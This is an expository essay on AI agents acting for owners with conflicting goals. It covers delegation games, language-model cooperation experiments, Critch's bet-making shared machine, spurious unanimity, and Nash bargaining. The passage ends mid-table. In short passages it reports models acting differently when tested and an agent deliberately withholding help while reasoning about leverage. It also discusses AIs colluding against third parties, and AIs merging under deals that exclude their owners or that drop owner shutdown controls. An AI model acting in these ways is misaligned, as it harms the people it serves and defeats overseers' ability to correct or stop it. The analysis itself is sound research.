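# AI systems with different owners: conflict or convergence

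## Owners, their agents, and what counts as conflict or convergence

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf. Its owner is the person, firm or state it acts for (economists say "principal"). Agents already write software, set prices and trade shares, and as owners use more of them, one owner's agent increasingly deals with another's. When the owners want different things, their agents may fight over the outcome, agree on one, or come to behave alike without agreeing to, and who gains depends on which of these happens. Most of the vocabulary for this comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

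### Two cars, two roads

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) starts with an example of two self-driving cars, each carrying one passenger. Each car must take either the motorway (A) or the beach road (B). Route A is worth 6 to a car and route B is worth 2. Congestion reduces that value by 3 for each car if both take A, and by 2 if both take B. The passengers' preferences differ from the cars'. In every pair of numbers below, the first is for the first car or its passenger.

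| First car takes | Second car takes | Payoffs to the cars | Payoffs to the passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| A | B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| B | A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| B | B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

A set of numbers like this, representing how strongly someone prefers each outcome, is a utility function. In the cars' case, if the second car is on A, the first car gets 3 on A and 2 on B. If the second car is on B, the first car gets 6 on A and 0 on B. Route A is better for the first car either way, and the same is true for the second, so both take A and get 3 each. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no party can gain by changing only its own choice. If the cars had taken different roads, they would have got 8 in total, an average of 4.

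When both cars take A, the only way to relieve the congestion is for one to take the beach road, and that car drops from 3 to 2. On a single trip, both cars taking A is therefore Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for one car without being worse for the other. Both can do better only through an arrangement between them. If they take turns on the beach road, or toss a coin before each trip to decide who takes it, each averages 4.

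The first car's passenger likes the sea. If the first car takes the beach road and the second takes the motorway, the passengers get 4 and 6, the highest payoff in the table for each, so their interests do not conflict. They get 2 and 3 in the traffic jam because the first car chose by a utility function that was not its passenger's.

That is a control problem, because an agent fails to do what its own owner wants. Suppose instead that the passengers' numbers were identical to the cars'. Both cars would still take A, and each would now be serving its passenger faithfully, but the passengers together would still be worse off than they could be. That is a cooperation problem. Both problems produce the same traffic jam, but they need largely different remedies. Making the first car more obedient would solve the control problem without helping with the cooperation problem.

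### Measuring control and cooperation

Sourbut and colleagues call a situation a "delegation game" when each owner has one agent and only the agents act. (A single machine serving several owners raises separate questions about how much weight each owner's goals get.) Sourbut and colleagues divide both control and cooperation into alignment (what the agents prefer) and capability (how well they pursue it), which gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

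Individual alignment compares an agent's utility function with its owner's. Utility numbers have no natural zero or unit, so the method shifts and rescales both functions to a common form and then takes the distance between them. A score of 1 means identical preferences and 0 means exactly opposite ones. If distance is measured simply, as the largest gap on any single outcome, the first car scores 1/3 and the second scores 5/6.

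Individual capability measures how well an agent responds to what the others are doing. The score is where the agent's result falls between the worst and the best it could get, given the others' choices. A car that always takes A scores 1, even if its passenger wanted to see the water.

The measure of collective alignment uses each agent's distance from an imaginary agent that cares only about the total, and gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. The two cars score 1/3. Their interests overlap because neither gains from a jam, but each would like the motorway to itself.

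Collective capability measures how much of the loss from selfish play the agents recover. With faultless drivers, the score is zero at the worst Nash equilibrium, where the average is 3, and one at the best available average, 4. Cars that averaged 3.5 would score one half, whether they did so by talking, making binding promises or following a convention.

The four measures are independent, so fixing any three leaves the fourth free to take any value. High scores on control therefore don't show how well the agents cooperate, and the paper proves that owners can lose almost all the achievable benefit when cooperation fails. The proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Each owner's payoffs are scaled so that the best result is 1 and the worst is 0. Mutual cooperation yields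 an average of 1 − x/2 and mutual defection an average of x/2, where x is an arbitrarily small positive number. If both owners have perfectly aligned, perfectly capable agents, both agents defect, because that is the only equilibrium, and the owners lose an average of 1 − x compared with mutual cooperation. At x = 0.02, they get 0.01 each instead of 0.99.

A second proof uses the Traveller's Dilemma to show that this can happen even to agents with nearly the same preferences. Two travellers each choose a sum of money from a list, and both receive the lower of the two, with a small bonus for whoever named it and a small penalty for the other. Both want the sums to be high, but each gains a little by undercutting the other by one step, so they end up at the lowest sum on the list. As the list grows longer, collective alignment and the share of the possible benefit that the owners lose both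 approach 1.

The paper's main theorem puts the pieces together as a limit on how far the owners can fall short of their best attainable average. Simplified a little, it reads:

owners' loss ≤ M + r × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC) × (w* − w₀)] + R

M grows with the misalignment between agents and their own owners, and is zero when there is none. Inside the brackets, w* is the best average the agents could reach, w₀ is their average at the worst Nash equilibrium, and wₑ is the corresponding average when agents make mistakes. The first bracketed term is the loss from individual incompetence, and the second is the loss from failing to cooperate, which shrinks as collective capability (CC) rises. The factor r converts the agents' units into the owners'. The incompetence term can be large even when individual errors are tiny, and the paper constructs games in which such errors wipe out nearly all of the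 available welfare.

R complicates this because agents that cooperate perfectly maximise their own total, which may implicitly give one owner more weight than another. So even with maximum scores for control and both kinds of capability, the theory guarantees the owners only a Pareto optimal outcome. To guarantee the highest average as well, the agents' utilities must be in the same proportions as the owners'. Otherwise, the agents' average can be a loose guide to the owners'. In the car example, if the two cars achieve an average of exactly 3.5, the passengers' average can be as low as 2.75 or as high as about 4.56, against a best possible 5.

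Collective alignment bounds the gap between the best attainable average and the ideal average, in which everybody gets their favourite outcome at once. For the cars, the best attainable average is 4 and the ideal is 6, and no amount of skill can close that gap.

Sourbut and colleagues then tested the theory on randomly generated games. They held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, generating 25 games with about ten outcomes each at every step. The owners' average welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to small games being easy to coordinate in. The pattern held in games with up to a thousand outcomes, though the theoretical limits became looser. When they tried to estimate the measures from limited observations, they found alignment much easier to estimate than capability, because someone who only sees two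 agents together cannot tell how well either would do alone.

These experiments use sampled numbers that satisfy the definitions and involve no AI systems. They confirm that the measures behave as intended, but they don't measure how often real agents leave their owners in the position of the two travellers. The paper also shows, without needing data, that making every agent loyal and clever is not enough, and that is mostly what I would take from it if I were deciding which agent to deploy.

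### Contention, and three things "convergence" can mean

Contention is what owners and third parties lose through disputes, including losses from fighting and the missed gains from deals that nobody made. In the car game, it is 1 per car per trip, plus the losses of the drivers stuck behind in the jam. Low contention does not imply a fair result. If a dispute ends early because one owner has a much weaker agent, the total loss may be very small and that owner may still end up badly off.

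People who expect AI agents to "converge" may mean any of three things. The first is settlement, in which agents with opposed goals agree on an outcome and stop contesting it, as the cars do if they take turns on the motorway. The second is uniformity, in which agents behave alike because they share a model, training or information. Two cars running the same software on the same traffic data will both pick A, so their similarity causes the jam. The third is collusion, in which agents cooperate at the expense of third parties. If the cars belonged to rival taxi firms, and each kept to one road and raised the fare there, the firms would gain at their passengers' expense.

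*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides the ways groups of AI systems fail along similar lines. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, defined broadly as any outcome that is not Pareto optimal when interests partly overlap. Both a lawsuit and an overfished lake fit this definition. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as can happen in a market.

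Settlement is not on that list because it is the outcome when there is no conflict. Contention is similar to conflict but broader. On a single trip, the jam on route A is contention but not conflict, because it is Pareto optimal even though the cars lose 2 between them. Once the cars can take turns, the jam counts as both.

The report treats uniformity as a source of risk, not a failure in itself, because identical agents can all fail at once. That seems right, since uniformity can also help. In one of the report's experiments, two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. Unmodified copies failed in 2 of 40 simulations. After the researchers trained one copy on the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left, the pair failed in 31 of 40.

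Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which may get worse as agents become more capable, because these problems come from the agents' goals.

### How far to trust a cooperative language model

Much of the evidence about AI agents with different owners comes from language models playing games. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, an essay by Cecilia Elena Tilli, gives several reasons to treat this evidence with caution. Small changes in how a game is described can alter what a model does, even when the game itself stays the same. The classic games are famous enough to appear in training data. Models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A model that pursues its goal only weakly may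 also look cooperative because it never worked out how to take advantage of the other players, which would give false reassurance about more capable successors.

Framing was already a concern with older models. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Lorè and Heydari found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to whether a game involved, say, a diplomatic relation or a casual friend, while GPT-4 reasoned better about the game's underlying structure. Weak goal pursuit is harder to identify, since a poor result may only show that the task was too difficult. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore infers a model's abilities from subtasks and treats goal-directedness separately.

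*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test. Six players start with 40 units each and pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone loses their remaining savings with probability p. If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps an average of 36 units when p is 0.1 and 4 when p is 0.9. A player who cares about average payoff should therefore want the group to pay only when p is 0.9.

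Four of the five models paid roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying benefited nobody. Strong risk aversion might explain the first result but not the second. Huynh and colleagues also ran 1,000 games in which one model faced five scripted partners. The model played optimally in only 186, and in all of those the equal share happened to be the best choice. When asked separately, some models correctly identified which option earned more, but then kept paying as before.

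At zero risk, removing the moral language from the prompt made little difference, but telling the agent that only its own payoff mattered sharply reduced contributions. Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4. The original prompt stated no goal, so these agents were arguably doing as their owners asked. Even with this instruction, most of the models did not adjust their contributions to the size of the risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the equal share at high risk.

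Tests of groups made up of one model can also miss a weakness. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always met the target, but a group of five copies and one Qwen3-235B, which tends to pay nothing in the last round, met it in only 11 of 30 games.

The study covers one game and five models, chosen as plausible options for running many agents at scale. Two of the models ran without extended reasoning, and models that reason at length before answering do seem to be more strategic. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 responded more to a partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines 8,807 private reasoning notes that agents produced while sharing a task, and finds that some agents withheld help deliberately. OpenAI's o3 repeatedly wrote about leverage and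 bargaining position. Without the notes, its failure would have been easy to confuse with that of GPT-4.1-mini, which used almost no such language and apparently did badly because it was incompetent.

Models that reason are still sensitive to framing. *SODE* (2026) reports that a prompt stressing the long run changed how much a reasoning model cooperated with a generous partner, but hardly affected a model without such reasoning. Reasoning also does not make models behave alike. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that frontier models play competitive games in similar ways but differ 48-fold in how much they cooperate, and that the company that trained a model explains more of this difference than the model's size or reasoning ability. A cooperative result may therefore reflect the developer's training choices more than the situation.

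The 2026 work weakens the caution for reasoning models, some of which clearly act strategically, but the caution still applies to the cheaper models that owners are likely to deploy in bulk. Experiments deserve more weight if the agents had an explicit goal and their behaviour changed when the researchers changed the payoffs.

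## One machine serving two owners who disagree

Two firms or two states that want different things can build one machine to serve both of them, instead of using separate agents. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) presents this as a way to avoid an arms race. Two nations that fail to agree on what a joint AI system should do may each rush to build their own, which leaves each less time to make its system safe. A couple buying a household robot faces a similar choice on a smaller scale, since they may otherwise end up with two robots that have conflicting orders. In both cases, the owners have to agree in advance how much the machine will favour each of them, and the harder they find that, the more likely they are to end up with rival machines.

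### Why the joint goal is a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi published the standard answer in 1955. His theorem, as Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler set it out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), has three assumptions:

- Each owner ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility (the utility of every possible outcome times its probability, added up), and so does the machine.
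- Everyone agrees on the probabilities.
- If all the owners are indifferent between two prospects, so is the machine.

The machine's utility function is therefore a weighted sum of the owners' functions, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, plus a constant that doesn't affect any decision. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each owner's utility counts.

To see why, call the owners Alice and Bob, as Critch does. The last assumption means that the machine's rating of a prospect can depend only on what the prospect is worth to each of them. Say the machine gives a rating of 4 to a prospect worth 10 to Alice and nothing to Bob, 6 to the reverse, and zero to a prospect worth nothing to either. A coin toss between the first two is worth 5 to each owner. Since the machine also works by expected utility, it has to rate the toss at 5, halfway between 4 and 6. The same reasoning applies at any other odds, so the rating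 must be a weighted sum of the owners' utilities, with weights in this case of 0.4 for Alice and 0.6 for Bob.

Critch derives the weighted sum without assuming that the machine has a utility function. The proof represents each policy the machine could follow as a point whose coordinates are its expected value to Alice and its expected value to Bob. The machine can choose between policies at random before it starts, so every point on the line between two attainable points is also attainable, which makes the region of attainable points convex. A Pareto optimal policy lies on the outer edge of this region, so a straight line can be drawn through its point without cutting into the region. The slope of that line gives the weights. Owners who choose a Pareto optimal policy are therefore maximizing some weighted sum of their expected values, whether or not they think in those terms.

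Neither argument determines which weights to use. A machine that gives Alice a weight of 1 and Bob a weight of 0 is Pareto optimal, but Bob would be unlikely to help pay for it. Since utility has no natural unit, the weights also depend on the scale used for each owner's utilities. If all of Bob's utilities are multiplied by ten, his weight must be divided by ten to leave the machine's behaviour unchanged. The weights have to be set some other way, such as by bargaining, and an owner may lie to raise their own weight.

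Real owners and machines will not satisfy the unanimity condition exactly, but *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations still yield a rule close to a weighted sum. Allowing disagreement about the probabilities weakens the weighted-sum result much more.

### A bet on the weather

Suppose Alice and Bob's machine will divide a cake tomorrow. Alice thinks the chance of rain is 90% and Bob thinks it is 10%, though neither cares about the weather for its own sake. Each values a whole cake at 1 and half a cake at 0.5, so an even split is worth 0.5 to each. Now suppose the machine will instead give the whole cake to Alice if it rains and to Bob if it stays dry. Alice expects this plan to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 to her. Bob also expects 0.9, because he thinks there is a 90% chance it will stay dry, so both prefer this plan to an even split.

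A machine that maximises a fixed weighted sum has no reason to carry out the plan. The weather is already known when the machine divides the cake, so the sum depends only on how much each person gets. If Alice has the higher weight, she gets the whole cake whatever the weather. If the weights are equal, every division scores the same, and the machine would follow the plan only if it happened to use the weather as a tie-breaker.

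*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) closes that loophole by making the owners risk-averse. Its version uses the colour of the cake instead of the weather, and each owner values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30.

| What the machine does | Worth to Alice, by her beliefs | Worth to Bob, by his beliefs | Total the two actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the cake evenly | 20 | 20 | 40 |
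| Gives it all to Alice | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Gives it all to Bob | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Gives it to Alice if it rains, to Bob if dry | 27 | 27 | 30 |

Let r be Alice's fixed weight and 1 − r be Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − r), and an even split scores 20. If r is between one third and two thirds, the machine splits the cake whatever the weather, and each owner gets 20. Outside that range, one owner always gets the whole cake. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie and the machine can use the weather to choose between them, but one owner still can't expect more than 20. No fixed r gives both owners 27, so maximizing a fixed weighted sum is not Pareto optimal for owners who disagree this strongly.

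### How the weights move

Critch's result, which Critch and Russell restate for machines that make a series of decisions, describes what a Pareto optimal machine has to do. At each step it should choose the action with the highest value of:

w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂[U₂]

P₁ is the probability that Alice's original beliefs assigned to everything the machine has observed, taking the machine's own past actions as given. E₁[U₁] is the action's expected benefit to Alice, according to her beliefs after updating on those observations. P₂ and E₂[U₂] are the same quantities for Bob. The machine therefore uses each owner's own beliefs to work out what is good for that owner, without combining them into a compromise view of the world, and gives more weight to the owner whose beliefs better predicted its observations.

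In the cake example, both weights start at 0.5. If it rains, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for an even split, so she gets it. If the day is dry, the same calculation gives the cake to Bob. The machine carries out the bet, from which each owner had expected 27.

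Under this rule, the machine doesn't bet when the owners disagree too little. If Alice gives rain a 60% chance and Bob gives it 40%, rain moves the weights only to 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 18 and splitting it scores 20, so the machine splits it. The owners would have wanted this beforehand too, since by their own beliefs each expected 18 from the bet and 20 from an even split. With these utilities, the bet is better than an even split only if each owner is more than two thirds sure of winning.

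Over many observations the weights can change a lot. Suppose the machine divides a cake every day, and every day Alice gives rain a 90% chance and Bob gives it 10%, regardless of earlier weather. Each wet day multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by nine, and each dry day divides it by nine. If the weights start equal, the ratio is 729 to 1 after three wet days in a row. An owner who gave zero probability to something that then happens loses all weight permanently, because a weight multiplied by zero stays at zero, so an overconfident owner can lose much more than one day's cake.

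The proof combines the two owners' outlooks into one gamble, decided by a hidden coin flipped before the machine started. If the coin came up heads, which has probability w₁, the world works as Alice believes and the machine should maximise her utility. If it came up tails, the world works as Bob believes and the machine should maximise his. A machine that maximises expected utility in this imaginary situation maximises exactly the weighted sum that Pareto optimality requires. As it observes the world, it should update its probability of heads by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, and that probability serves as Alice's weight. The resemblance is only algebraic, because an observation can raise Alice's weight without being evidence that she deserves more. The weights change because both owners preferred, before the machine observed anything, a machine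 whose weights would change. When the owners' beliefs are the same, P₁ and P₂ are equal and cancel out, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights as a special case.

Owners may also differ in patience, which makes their weights drift even when they agree about the facts. Suppose Alice values each year at 90% of the year before and Bob values it at 50%. If their weights start equal, then by the fifth year Alice's interests count about 19 times as much as Bob's, because Bob cared so little about that year when they signed. The machine's current state alone does not show how far the weights have drifted. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) argues that the machine's rewards must therefore be "non-Markovian", meaning that they depend on its history as well as its current state.

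### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both favour the bet, but they cannot both be right about the weather. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997), Mongin (2015) argues that an impartial observer should disregard this kind of agreement. His example is a poor country deciding whether to accept a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience and change nothing else. Everyone wants the bridge, but each group would oppose it if its members accepted the other group's forecast. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity because people agree on what to do for opposing reasons.

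Mongin's argument has the general form of the cake bet. Two people rank two outcomes in opposite orders, and one thinks an event is more likely than not while the other thinks it is less likely than not. Both will prefer the arrangement that gives each person their favourite outcome in the case that person expects. Mongin shows that under the standard axioms for decisions under uncertainty, any difference in two people's probabilities is enough to produce such events, so cases of spurious agreement are endless.

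Gilboa and colleagues use the example of a duel between two gentlemen. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each is 85% confident of winning, fighting is worth (0.85 × 1) − (0.15 × 5) = 0.10 to him, so both prefer to fight. If they agreed on any odds, at least one of them would back out. If society applies the Pareto principle mechanically, it must rank the duel above peace. *Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article, gives the version that matters most for states, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

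Gilboa and colleagues would therefore count unanimity only when everyone accepts the probabilities involved. From that narrower condition they prove that society's utility function must be a linear combination of the individuals' utility functions, and its probabilities a linear combination of theirs. If Alice and Bob have equal weights, the machine gives rain a 50% chance and splits the cake. A later paper, *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013), judges a deal by whether some single belief, if everyone held it, could justify the deal for each party. The cake bet fails this test. If the shared probability of rain is q, Alice gains only if 30q is more than 20, and Bob only if 30(1 − q) is more than 20, so q would have to be both above two thirds and below one third. A swap in which Alice takes the icing and Bob takes the sponge would pass, because it depends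 on their different tastes, which, unlike beliefs, cannot be mistaken.

The last column of the table supports the critics. Each owner expects to gain 7 from the bet, but if one is willing to add their utilities together, they end up with a total of 30 whatever the weather, compared with 40 from an even split.

Economists have tried to find a rule that respects every unanimous preference (the Pareto principle) and still gives the group a coherent view of its own. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) cites the earlier finding that, when people's beliefs differ, a group that follows the Pareto principle and maximises expected utility using a single set of beliefs must have a dictator. The paper proves a similar impossibility for a wider class of preferences. Critch's machine avoids the dictator by giving up the single set of beliefs.

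Another approach lets the group leave some options unranked when its members' beliefs conflict. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a second condition to the Pareto principle: the group should never rank one option at least as high as another unless at least one member does. Under both conditions, the group can respect everyone's preferences only if all members share one set of probabilities. The cake example shows why these conditions are hard to meet. A group that adds the two utilities with equal weights ranks the even split above the bet whatever the weather, although neither Alice nor Bob does. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) gets more positive results in the easier case where the probabilities are given, and characterises rules that preserve forms of unanimity that earlier rules left out.

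Mongin asks what an impartial observer has reason to endorse. The owners can reply with Critch's argument, which is about what two owners would agree to build. Alice and Bob each believe they will lose 7 if the machine refuses to bet, and that may be enough to make separate machines look better to them. Refusing also would not protect them if they could bet with each other some other way.

Critch also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which rules out bets that one of them would regret on learning what the other knows. Mongin's example shows how much this matters. An urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Alice and Bob each draw a ball in private and put it back, and both draw white. Each thinks the number of white balls drawn is unlikely to be even, because the other probably drew black, which would make the total one. Anyone who hears both estimates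 can work out that both drew white, so the total is two. Alice and Bob agree even about the probability and are still wrong, and they would correct themselves as soon as they compared estimates. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that Gilboa and colleagues' narrower condition also allows mistaken agreement of this kind.

So owners should pool what they know before they fix the weights. Critch concedes that this will often be unrealistic, because the holder of valuable information may want something in return, and he suggests that Alice might give up some of her weight in exchange for what Bob has seen. Any disagreement that remains after they share information is a real difference in outlook. Two firms seem entitled to bet their own money on such a difference. Two governments have a much weaker case for doing so, since the people who would bear the loss may never have shared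 their government's confidence.

### When the loser wants to leave

After a wet night, Bob's share is nothing, and he would rather have half. He agreed to the plan when he thought it had a 90% chance of giving him the cake, but that reasoning doesn't oblige him to like the result. If either owner can insist on an even split once the weather is known, the loser always will, so the bet is worth only 20 to each of them from the start. If the loser's only way out is to wreck the machine, threatening to do so may get him a share, or both owners may end up with nothing. Shifting weights therefore add a source of dispute that a fixed even split does not have. Critch and Russell say that the gains they describe depend on owners upholding the contract after its bets have settled. They leave the case in which owners keep some control over a running machine for future work.

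The obvious remedy is to make the machine binding on both owners, so that neither can stop or redirect it alone. This keeps an owner from withdrawing from a losing bet, but it is less safe because it also keeps that owner from switching off the machine alone if it goes wrong. Requiring both owners to approve a shutdown helps if the fault hurts both of them, but if it favours one, that owner can refuse.

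Smaller bets reduce the loser's temptation to walk out. In the version where half a cake is worth 0.5, if each owner is guaranteed a quarter of the cake, the winner gets three quarters and the plan is worth 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7 to each owner by its own beliefs. That is less than 0.9 but better than an even split, and the loser would give up its quarter by walking out. A guarantee at least as good as the loser's fallback, which is what it would get with no agreement, could remove its reason to leave. Critch lists fallbacks as something his theorem does not handle. A policy can be Pareto optimal and still offer an owner less than it could get alone, and his condition concerns what owners expect when they sign, before either has lost.

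### Merging goals instead of fighting

Some writers on internet forums expect advanced AIs, rather than their owners, to build the joint machine. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, Dai (2008) compares two AIs with two corporations that want to cooperate. If the corporations trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals when one side knows more than the other. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the new firm has to monitor its managers and staff. Two AIs could instead create a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it all their information and assets. They would need to check its goal only once, while building it. Dai concludes that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single AI.

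In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai draws two consequences for humans. First, AIs that can merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that they would, and that the same laws would protect human property. Second, an AI that its owner can shut down or alter might be unable to merge with one that lacks such controls, so owners who insist on keeping control could be at a disadvantage. The same tension arises when Alice and Bob want a binding machine.

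A merger would be good for Alice and Bob only if each AI has exactly its owner's goal, because the merger would then be a settlement on the owners' behalf. If the AIs' goals have drifted from their owners', the merged machine serves the AIs under a deal that excludes the owners and leaves them worse off. The claim about merging does not distinguish between these cases.

To merge, each AI must first be able to verify the other's goals. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a forum discussion that began as a challenge to Dai's argument, points out that AIs look increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions that anyone could add together. Inspecting each other's code might help them no more than studying each other's brain scans helps humans. Testing a copy in a sealed environment could also fail, since AIs would find it as hard as humans do to build an environment that reveals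 how the copy would behave elsewhere. One reply is that self-improving AIs will tend to acquire explicit goals, because stable goals are harder for others to manipulate. Another is that AIs could negotiate and jointly build a successor with compromise values, without writing down a utility function.

The objection fits present systems better than the future ones that the replies are about. Most of the language models that Huynh and colleagues tested responded more to the prompt than to the payoffs, so it would be hard to say which utility function to take from such a model into a merger.

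The merger also has to be enforceable. An AI that hands over its assets first is vulnerable if the other holds back, and checking the new machine's goal does little good if one side can tamper with it afterwards. Dai suggests that minds able to modify themselves could adopt a common goal, supervised by a trusted third party, but notes that this process may stop when only two groups are left because no third party remains. Two rival states face much the same problem. Handing over assets in stages would limit what either side could lose at once, though the final stage would still need trust or an outside guarantor.

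Lastly, the two sides have to agree on the weights. An AI that can make binding promises is a better partner once they have agreed, but it is more dangerous before then because its promises can make agreement harder to reach. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each does so before it can verify what the other has done, the demands add up to 120% and neither successor can back down.

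The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes a remedy called a "safe Pareto improvement", a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, two sides with an even chance of winning a ruinous fight could agree to toss a coin for the prize whenever their demands clash. Their demands and chances stay the same, but they avoid the damage of a fight. The Center favors these changes because they do not shift bargaining power or require the parties to agree on what is fair. It also warns that AIs, or the people supervising them, might make commitments that rule these changes out before anyone proposes them.

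Dai's proposal also leaves open what the merged machine should believe, though he writes in a note at the end of his message that it would average the two AIs' beliefs and, separately, their utility functions. Gilboa and colleagues derive this kind of rule, and with equal weights it would have Alice and Bob's machine split the cake. Critch's result implies that two AIs with different beliefs would both prefer a merger with shifting weights, since each would expect to do better from it. They would then need the merged machine to keep serving the winner after the loser had changed its mind. This is easier if the original AIs no longer exist, but much harder if their owners are still around to object.

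## How wealth, bargaining power and false reports decide whose goals count

Before Alice and Bob can share a machine, they have to agree on how much each owner's goals will count, and then each has to tell the machine what their goals are. An owner who has more money or a better alternative to sharing has an advantage in the bargaining. After the bargaining, an owner may also gain an advantage by lying to the machine about their goals.

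### Nash's bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash, after whom economists named the Nash equilibrium, proposed a rule for dividing a gain that two parties can only get together. It uses what each possible deal is worth to each party, and each party's fallback if the talks fail. The parties should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks:

(Alice's utility − her fallback) × (Bob's utility − his fallback)

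Suppose the shared machine will earn 100 units of money, and both owners value every unit equally. Alice could earn 40 with a machine of her own, and Bob could earn 10. If Alice takes x, the product of their gains over these fallbacks is (x − 40) × (90 − x), which is largest at x = 65, so Alice gets 65 and Bob gets 35. Sharing earns them 50 more than they could earn separately, and each gets half of that extra 50 on top of their fallback.

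Alice gets nearly twice as much as Bob because she would still have 40 if the talks failed. Each unit added to her fallback raises her share by half a unit, so she can gain by spending on an alternative she never uses. If she could raise her fallback from 40 to 70 by spending 10 on plans for a rival machine, her share would rise from 65 to 80. She would be 5 better off after the expense and Bob would be 15 worse off, so together they would lose the 10 spent on the plans.

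Nash derived the product from four conditions, or axioms:

- The deal is Pareto optimal.
- If the parties' positions are identical, they get the same.
- Changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility does not change the deal.
- Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen does not change the one they choose.

Only the product rule satisfies all four conditions. The first three settle the example above, because subtracting the fallbacks leaves two people in identical positions with 50 units to share. The fourth matters when the parties value money differently.

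Suppose both fallbacks are zero, but Alice is rich and Bob is poor. An extra unit is worth the same to Alice however many of the 100 she already has, so her utility is her share, x. Each extra unit is worth less to Bob than the one before, and his utility is the square root of his share, √(100 − x). The product x√(100 − x) is largest at x = 66⅔, so Alice gets two thirds.

We can see how the axioms lead to this deal by measuring Alice's utility in multiples of 66⅔ and Bob's in multiples of √33⅓. The deal is then worth 1 to each of them, and no other division gives them a total of more than 2. If every pair of utilities adding up to 2 or less were available, Alice and Bob would be in identical positions and would take 1 each. The deals actually available give only some of those pairs, but they include 1 each, so by the fourth axiom Alice and Bob still choose it.

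Bob does worse because he is more afraid of getting nothing. He would accept a guaranteed 25 units instead of a 50% chance of 100, while Alice would want 50. She can therefore hold out for more at the same risk of the talks breaking down.

Wealth can also make a party more patient in bargaining. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns making offers, and the prize loses value to them with each round of delay. If both value money at face value, and each round reduces the prize's value by 5% for Alice and 10% for Bob, she gets about 69% when she makes the first offer and about 66% when he does. In both cases, they agree on the first offer.

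### Equal weights, votes and Arrow's theorem

Owners who think wealth should not matter could give each other equal weights in the machine's goal. But they would first have to choose a scale for each person's utility, and for rich Alice and poor Bob that choice almost entirely determines the outcome.

| Rule | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's solution | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Equal weights, with utilities x and √(100 − x) | 99.75 | 0.25 |
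| Equal weights, after setting each owner's utility for all 100 units to 1 | 75 | 25 |
| Equal weights, with both owners on a common scale of need | 0 | 100 |

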